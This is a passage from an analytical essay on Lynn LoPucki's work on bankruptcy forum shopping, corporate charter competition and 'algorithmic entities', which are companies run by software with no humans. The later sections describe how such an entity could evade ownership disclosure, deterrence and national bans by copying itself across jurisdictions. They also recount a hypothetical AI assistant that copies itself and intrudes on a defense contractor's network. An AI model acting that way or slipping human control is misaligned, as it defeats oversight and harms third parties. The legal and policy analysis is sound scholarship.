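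That last result is somewhat doubtful. Heavy losses before bankruptcy ought to make a company harder to save, and an earlier study of 78 companies by Denning, Ferris and Lawless, which LoPucki and Doherty cite, found that more profitable companies reorganized more successfully. LoPucki and Doherty's sample included only 16 refilings, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

Rasmussen and Thomas also argued that a higher refiling rate might be worth accepting in return for faster cases. They used averages of 510 days for an ordinary case in Delaware and 620 in other courts outside New York. If cost is proportional to time, a case that costs 1 elsewhere costs about 0.8 in Delaware. They put the chance of a second case at 10 percent elsewhere and 30 percent in Delaware. Leaving out interest, the expected cost is then 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.10 elsewhere and 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 in Delaware,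 so Delaware is cheaper even though companies there are three times as likely to refile.

The result depends on the refiling rates. With the 2002 study's rates of 42 percent in Delaware and 4 percent elsewhere, the cost is about 1.14 in Delaware and 1.04 elsewhere. It is also doubtful that Delaware was faster. The averages came from a study by LoPucki and Theodore Eisenberg, who found no significant difference between Delaware and the other courts after controlling for prepackaging. The calculation also leaves out how businesses did after reorganizing in Delaware, where on average they lost money afterward.

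Stephen Lubben, a bankruptcy scholar, doubted that Delaware mattered at all. *The Delaware Thing* (Lubben 2007) reported a statistical model in which economic conditions and prepackaging seemed to matter more than the court. LoPucki replied in the comments that his claim was about 1991 to 1996, when Delaware was on the rise. He said that other courts copied Delaware's methods from 1997 to 2000 and that their refiling rates rose to match Delaware's.

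If other courts' results got worse after they copied Delaware, that would be better evidence of cause than the original gap, because the courts would have changed while their location stayed the same. But the economy changed too. Large public companies filed 15 bankruptcies in 1996 and 97 in 2001, so companies that came out of any court in the late 1990s soon ran into a bad period. Lubben also questioned the choice of 1996 as the dividing line, though LoPucki and Doherty had explained in 2002 that they chose it because Delaware went from no cases to dominance in those years.

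LoPucki and Doherty write that their findings do not prove the court responsible, but they challenge skeptics to name the "Omitted Variable that Would Save Delaware". Under LoPucki's own theory, that variable could be the kind of managers Delaware attracts. If case placers choose a lenient court, Delaware will draw managers who want to avoid painful changes, and some of their companies would have failed anywhere. LoPucki and Doherty would answer that a good court finds such problems and forces the company to fix them. The refiling data can't settle this, because companies chose their courts and nobody knows how the same companies would have done elsewhere. The data do show that there was a large gap in the early 1990s and that the most popular court had the worst record.

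### What LoPucki means by corruption

In 2001 LoPucki's explanation was fairly mild. As Rasmussen and Thomas summarize it, he thought creditors and others had underestimated the risk of a Delaware reorganization, and he proposed publishing the failure rates so that courts could compete on better information. Rasmussen and Thomas found it hard to believe that such experienced people could be wrong for so long. LoPucki answered in *Can the Market Evaluate Legal Regimes?* that the participants in even a sophisticated market can make a huge mistake, and that by the time they discover it, they may all be locked into using the same court.

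By 2005 LoPucki no longer thought information was enough. In *Courting Failure*, he argues that the people who choose the court benefit from the choice whether or not the company survives, so judges who want cases must keep offering them more. He concludes that the only solution is to end the competition among courts. In their review of the book, Ayotte and Skeel describe him as a measured observer who had become an "increasingly vocal critic".

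Many readers took the subtitle's claim that competition for big cases "is corrupting the bankruptcy courts" as an accusation of bribery. In his 2007 reply to Lubben, LoPucki defined a corrupt judge more narrowly, as one who, in bad faith, puts attracting future cases ahead of what the judge believes is right. He said he had never called any particular judge or court corrupt and had no way to know what a judge was thinking. He claimed that the overall pattern of decisions could not exist without that kind of corruption.

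This is a strong claim to base on a pattern. Judges who sincerely believed that quick, agreed plans were best would approve the same plans and attract the same companies. Zywicki argues that the problems LoPucki found may be good-faith mistakes, which competition could help to correct. Lubben adds that nobody has shown that the lawyers and judges knew about the refilings, and that without such evidence the story is at best "a case of 'whoops.'" LoPucki's better evidence of motive is what some courts did openly. The Houston judges, for example, copied Delaware's procedures and announced that they would approve higher fees for lawyers who brought them cases. But even this shows only a wish to attract business, which LoPucki's definition separates from bad faith.

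The book soon became part of a debate in Congress over where companies may file for bankruptcy. In 1997, the National Bankruptcy Review Commission had recommended that companies lose the option of filing in their state of incorporation. According to LoPucki, Delaware's two senators kept that proposal from a vote. Senator John Cornyn of Texas tried again in 2005, but the option remained in the law. Zywicki, who testified at a Senate hearing that year, recalls Cornyn waving *Courting Failure* about. That June, Cornyn and Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware debated the issue in the newspaper Legal Times, with Cornyn relying on LoPucki's research and Biden attacking it. LoPucki replied in July, and LoPucki's older website has a link titled "The academics that don't say what Biden says they say".

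### Houston, Belk and the state of reform

LoPucki (2021), in *Who rules big-case bankruptcy?*, reports that Delaware's share of large public cases later fell from 69 percent in 2013 to 23 percent in 2020. Houston, Richmond and White Plains took 35 of the 57 cases filed in 2020 and early 2021. He argues that companies were now shopping for individual judges. Houston sent every big case to a panel of two judges, and White Plains had only one judge, so any company could get that judge by renting a shared office in the county. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis controlled 40 percent of all the cases and brought 11 of the 20 cases that Houston drew from other cities.

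LoPucki thinks judges also learned that a court loses future business if it turns cases away. In 2012 a New York judge sent Patriot Coal's case to St. Louis. New York's share of large cases fell from 33 percent that year to about 5 percent in 2019 and 2020. One transfer is a weak explanation for such a long decline, but LoPucki counts 193 forum-shopped cases after Patriot Coal, and none was transferred.

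Houston also offered speed, approving some plans just one day after filing. Belk, a department store chain, went through a one-day Chapter 11 there in 2021. LoPucki examined the case in *Chapter 11's Descent into Lawlessness* (2022), which won the American Bankruptcy Law Journal's prize for the year's best lead article, and in *The Lawlessness of Belk* (2023). In the 2021 article he goes beyond his earlier complaint about lenient judges and says courts can no longer attract big cases without breaking the Bankruptcy Code, the procedural rules and the judges' own code of conduct.

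The 2002 study gives some reason to worry about speed itself. In one of its models, a company that spent 100 days in bankruptcy had a 44 percent chance of failing again, compared with 18 percent for one that spent 500 days. But speed was no longer significant once LoPucki and Doherty also accounted for the court and other features of the case, and a one-day bankruptcy is far shorter than any they measured.

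LoPucki's CV lists an article on Belk, due in 2027, in which he debates the case with Roye Zur and with Robert Rasmussen, who criticized his work in 2001. It also lists *False Venue Claims Under Penalty of Perjury* (2025). A company filing for bankruptcy has to state why it belongs in its chosen district, on a form signed under penalty of perjury. The article considers whether companies get their preferred court by giving a false answer. If so, some forum shopping would be illegal under the present statute.

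Large companies still have a wide choice of courts. In the first half of 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Trends in Large Corporate Bankruptcy and Financial Distress* (2024), Delaware and the Southern District of Texas, which includes Houston, were still the most common places for them to file, and New Jersey passed New York's Southern District for the first time. According to an editor's note on LoPucki's 2021 article, academics and industry groups seeking reform have also complained to the chief counsel of the federal judiciary's rules committee about local rules that steer large cases to certain judges. Assigning cases randomly among a court's judges would make it harder for companies to pick a judge, but they could still pick the court. LoPucki expects little from new rules because he thinks the competing courts would ignore them, and he wants Congress to take away companies'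 choice of court.

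## From competition for charters to companies run by algorithms

Many companies could file for bankruptcy in Delaware only because they had bought their charters there. A charter is the document by which a state creates a corporation, and that state's company law governs the corporation wherever it does business. States and countries compete to sell charters by offering laws that companies prefer. LoPucki analyzed this trade in *Corporate Charter Competition*, published in the Minnesota Law Review in 2018.

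His summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog begins with three principles. A corporation can incorporate in any state and do business in all the others. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the chartering state's law governs the relations among its managers, directors and shareholders wherever it operates. If Florida passed a company law that Boat World's managers disliked, they could move the company's charter to Nevada without moving any boats, and Florida would have one fewer company to regulate.

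Most scholars approve of this competition. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, called it "the genius of American corporate law" in 1993 because it makes states sensitive to what investors want. In the standard account, Delaware won a race to the top by striking the best balance between managers and shareholders. LoPucki thinks the race has no top or bottom, and that deregulation is the only possible result when companies choose their own regulator. He doubts Delaware will keep its lead. Other states already had 19 percent of the market for public companies, and Delaware depends on specialized judges who will have little to do if shareholder disputes move to private arbitration. But he expects the competition to outlast Delaware's lead, because voters in a single state can't stop it.

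Public companies have to obey federal securities law whatever their charter, so "only" is too strong for them. LoPucki relies on that law himself in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), where he considers whether a computer program could secretly control a public company. Anyone who controls more than 5 percent of the shares has to disclose it, so he concludes that the program could stay hidden only through securities fraud. Private companies face no such rule, and for them his conclusion that the race is "to no meaningful regulation at all" is more plausible.

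*Algorithmic Entities* cites both of his best-known earlier works, but only on narrow points. LoPucki quotes *The Death of Liability* for the idea that a legal system runs on a few stable principles that its participants may not notice. He cites *Courting Failure* for Delaware's income from charters, which was 27 percent of the state's budget in 2004. The paper's argument also resembles that of *Courting Failure*. A state that wants charters, like a bankruptcy court that wants big cases, has to please the people who choose where to incorporate or file, and LoPucki sees ending the competition as the only remedy in both settings.

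He also argues that other scholars have underestimated what states are selling when they compete for charters. The chartering state's law can affect outsiders by determining whether an accident victim can collect from a company's owners and what the police can learn about those owners. It also determines who may control a company and whether the controller has to be human.

### A company with nobody in it

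Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, raised that last question in 2014. The law treats a computer program as property, so a program can't own anything or make a contract, but a limited liability company (LLC) can. Its owners, called members, run it under a contract known as an operating agreement, which can include almost any terms.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restates his method in four steps. A founder forms an LLC, has it adopt an operating agreement that commits it to follow a particular program's decisions, transfers the program and its hardware to the company, and then withdraws. The LLC now has no members, and the program's decisions bind it under the agreement.

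The program need not be very intelligent. Bayern's example is a vending machine business in which software pays people in Bitcoin to install and stock the machines, after checking that they have done the work. The business would need a way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected to the last step, arguing in 2017 that under New York's statute and the uniform act on which many states base theirs, an LLC without members can survive only briefly. LoPucki also found Bayern's reading of these statutes questionable. However, Bayern had already described a version that avoids the problem. The founder forms two LLCs with identical agreements, makes each the sole member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has the one member the law requires, and neither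 has a human member. LoPucki thinks such a pair is probably possible in nearly every American state.

He calls the result an algorithmic entity, meaning a legal entity for which a computer program makes the decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program but must no longer be able to change it.

Bayern had thought a corporation could not work this way, because its directors must be human. LoPucki noticed that Delaware requires a board of directors "except as may be otherwise provided" in its corporation statute or the company's certificate of incorporation. So in 2016 he formed BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate stating that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware granted the charter and accepted an annual report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

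The next step would be two corporations that manage each other, with one program making the decisions for both. LoPucki's experiment, which tested a missing board, suggests that Delaware's filing office would accept such companies. It doesn't show that a court would uphold the arrangement.

Scherer made a broader argument in the Nevada Law Journal in 2019. As Bayern describes it, Scherer thinks courts would refuse to allow companies without people, even if the wording of the LLC statutes permits them, because courts would find them too contrary to the statutes' purpose. Bayern replies that business law has accepted unexpected arrangements before. Lawyers once saw the single-shareholder company as a doubtful use of a loophole, and it is now routine. He adds that a founder could keep human members but make it nearly impossible for them to overrule the program, for example by requiring a vote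 they could never win. A court would find it hard to forbid this without also disrupting ordinary companies whose members are deadlocked.

Bayern has the stronger practical argument, because Scherer's objection would have to succeed in every state. If one state's courts accept the structure, other states will probably recognize it under the internal affairs doctrine. Still, LoPucki's newspaper article *Algorithmic entities* (2018) went too far in reporting a "consensus among legal scholars" that anyone with the means can lawfully put a program in control of a company, since his own law review article cites Scherer's objections.

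### Does it matter that the humans have left?

Bayern sees few dangers in this, because a program can already do nearly as much with one willing human partner. Companies own most AI systems, and their managers can choose how much to let the software decide.

LoPucki first explains what a program could do by running a company that it couldn't do alone. Software that encrypts people's files for ransom can collect payment in Bitcoin without a company, but it can't lease an office, sue a supplier or open a bank account with the money. A program could use a false human identity only until somebody discovered it. A company would give it a lawful identity and let it send a different employee to every meeting. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where being impossible to arrest is most useful.

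He then gives three reasons why removing the humans makes matters worse. The program may be more ruthless, since nearly every human controller would refuse to do some things. It is harder to deter, because nobody in control can go to prison or lose friends. It is also easy to copy, whereas someone who wants ten copies of an ordinary company has to find ten trustworthy managers or control all ten companies personally, which gives a court grounds to treat them as one business.

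LoPucki's argument about deterrence is weaker than it looks. He says it is impossible to deter such an entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them", but most law is concerned with the means. If a program's goal is profit, the prospect of damages can deter it from a fraud that would cost more than it brings in. The danger is greater when the goal itself is destructive, or when the entity has too little money for damages to deter it.

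LoPucki illustrates the value of copying with ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in each "would expect to survive in one". That is correct as an average, since 10 × 0.1 = 1, but survival isn't assured. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten jurisdictions adopt the ban is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one copy survives. With 22 jurisdictions, that chance rises to about 90 percent, and hundreds of governments sell charters.

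This result depends heavily on the governments deciding independently. If all ten were deciding whether to join the same treaty and always acted together, the average number of surviving copies would still be one, but the chance that any survived would be only 10 percent. The surviving copy would also need the other nine governments to let it do business. Under present law they usually would, though LoPucki acknowledges that governments can set conditions for foreign companies and seize property within their borders.

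LoPucki suggests that people might launch a business and then give up control of it for terrorism, charity, curiosity or the benefit of friends, but the most interesting reason he gives is to limit their own liability. A founder could tell the program to maximize returns and then surrender control. If the program later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and may have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness. Unlike the judgment-proof businesses in *The Death of Liability*, this business has no owners.

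### Hard to ban, hard to hold, hard to find

A government that wanted to prevent algorithmic entities would have to deal with many types of company. LoPucki found that programs could probably control the main types in the United States, including partnerships. He then examined eight foreign jurisdictions. All eight require a company to have owners from the start, but those owners can be other companies. The table gives the type of company most open to control by a program in each jurisdiction, as the law stood when he wrote.

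| Jurisdiction and type | Humans required | Who receives the owners' names | Can it move in and out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Nobody | Yes |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | The public | Yes, by selling its assets |
| United Kingdom company | One director | The public | Yes |
| China LLC | One director, one supervisor | The government | No |
| Germany GmbH | One director | The public | Yes |
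| Japan LLC | One representative | The government | No |
| India LLP | Two designated partners | The government | Yes, in two steps |
| Switzerland LLC | One managing director | The public | Yes |

Requiring a human director has limited effect because firms in many countries rent out nominee directors, who follow instructions and resign on request. Two such people have each held more than 4,000 directorships. LoPucki thinks the human roles carry real independent duties only in Switzerland and China.

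The last column of the table shows why a strict law would have little effect on its own. A company can change the law that governs it, without moving its warehouses or customers, by merging into a new company elsewhere, selling its assets to one, or converting its registration. Delaware and Nevada let a foreign company exist under their law and its home country's law at the same time, so it already has an alternative if its home country's law becomes unfavorable.

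The remaining obstacle is staying anonymous. Delaware's records list whoever filed the papers and an agent who accepts legal documents. Neither has to know who is behind the company. In many countries, specialist firms set up companies for customers, whose identities they must check under international standards. The political scientist J.C. Sharman and his colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

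Bank accounts were harder to get. In an earlier test, Sharman approached 54 firms and found 17 willing to form a company without independent proof of his identity, but only two of those also offered an anonymous bank account. He did obtain a Nevada corporation whose papers didn't mention him, and one of the five largest American banks opened an account for it online, but he had to send a scan of his driver's license, which showed an old address. A program would have to borrow a license or hire someone who had one.

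All three obstacles concern the regulation of companies. Governments might instead regulate the programs directly, and LoPucki accepts that this could work. He assumes it won't, because judging whether governments could control programs that can hide and copy themselves would take a technical analysis he does not attempt. His conclusion that algorithmic entities are "inevitable" therefore rests partly on an assumption he doesn't defend.

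### The disclosure law that passed

One reform LoPucki considered necessary was requiring every company to disclose its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. An algorithmic entity would have to report that it had none or falsely name someone, whom investigators could then question. But he wrote in 2018 that this was "not a presently viable reform". Versions of a bill had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and a tracking website had given the 2016 version a 1 percent chance of passing. He blamed the states' trade in anonymous companies.

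The Corporate Transparency Act, enacted on January 1, 2021, required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues recount what followed in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Courts soon blocked it nationwide, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies and then exempted them all. That left about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule, or 0.06 percent of the original number.

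The exemption became permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relief for small businesses and adds that FinCEN will delete the information Americans have already reported. On October 27, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the plaintiffs want the court to strike down the exemption and halt the deletion. The suit has not changed who must report, but if it succeeds, American companies could have to report again.

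LoPucki was wrong about Congress and has so far been right about the outcome, but events fit his explanation less well. Some states did defend their position as he would expect. In June 2026, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the act, arguing that regulating corporations is the states' business, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). But other states are suing to save the law, and the decision to gut it came from a federal administration that had promised to cut red tape. While the act applied, no state could attract companies by offering an escape from it. One federal statute had done what LoPucki thought almost impossible, but it was easier to undo than he might have feared because the Treasury could act without a new vote in Congress.

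For now, an American charter would suit an algorithmic entity well, because a Delaware company does not have to report its owners, while a foreign company registered to do business in the United States still has to report its foreign owners. Banks must still ask many corporate customers who owns them, although Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN has to revise that rule too.

### Companies as a way to control AI

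In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose deliberately putting AI systems in charge of companies. They begin by imagining a household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. AI systems from other firms join in. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

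Their answer is the "A-corp", a corporation that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an action counts as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The certificate links the action to a human owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can delegate limited powers to other programs.

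The A-corp is also meant to give the AI itself a reason to behave. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Arbel and colleagues expect the manager to share control only with programs that have the same goals, since programs with different goals might waste the company's property or get it sued. Badly run A-corps would go broke. The survivors would be stable units with consistent goals, and the threat of damages would influence them as it does other companies.

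This directly challenges LoPucki's claim that such entities can't be deterred, and it is persuasive for an AI system that needs its assets to last. It is less persuasive for an A-corp that does dangerous work with almost no money. The manager could rent its computers and pay out its earnings, much as LoPucki's imaginary Exxon rented its tankers, so a court judgment would put very little at risk.

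The proposal also depends on knowing who the human owners are and on preventing AI systems from using ordinary companies instead. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough, so they turn to legal mandates. LoPucki's work on charters suggests that mandates will be the hard part, because any government could attract customers by selling a version that doesn't require a human owner.

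LoPucki returned to AI in 2026, when he listed it first among the dangers in his argument for controller liability. Controller liability depends on actual control, so the owner of an A-corp who left every decision to the software might escape it. The algorithmic entity he described in 2018 has no human controller when the harm occurs, so a court would probably have to treat launching it as the wrongful act in order to hold anyone liable.
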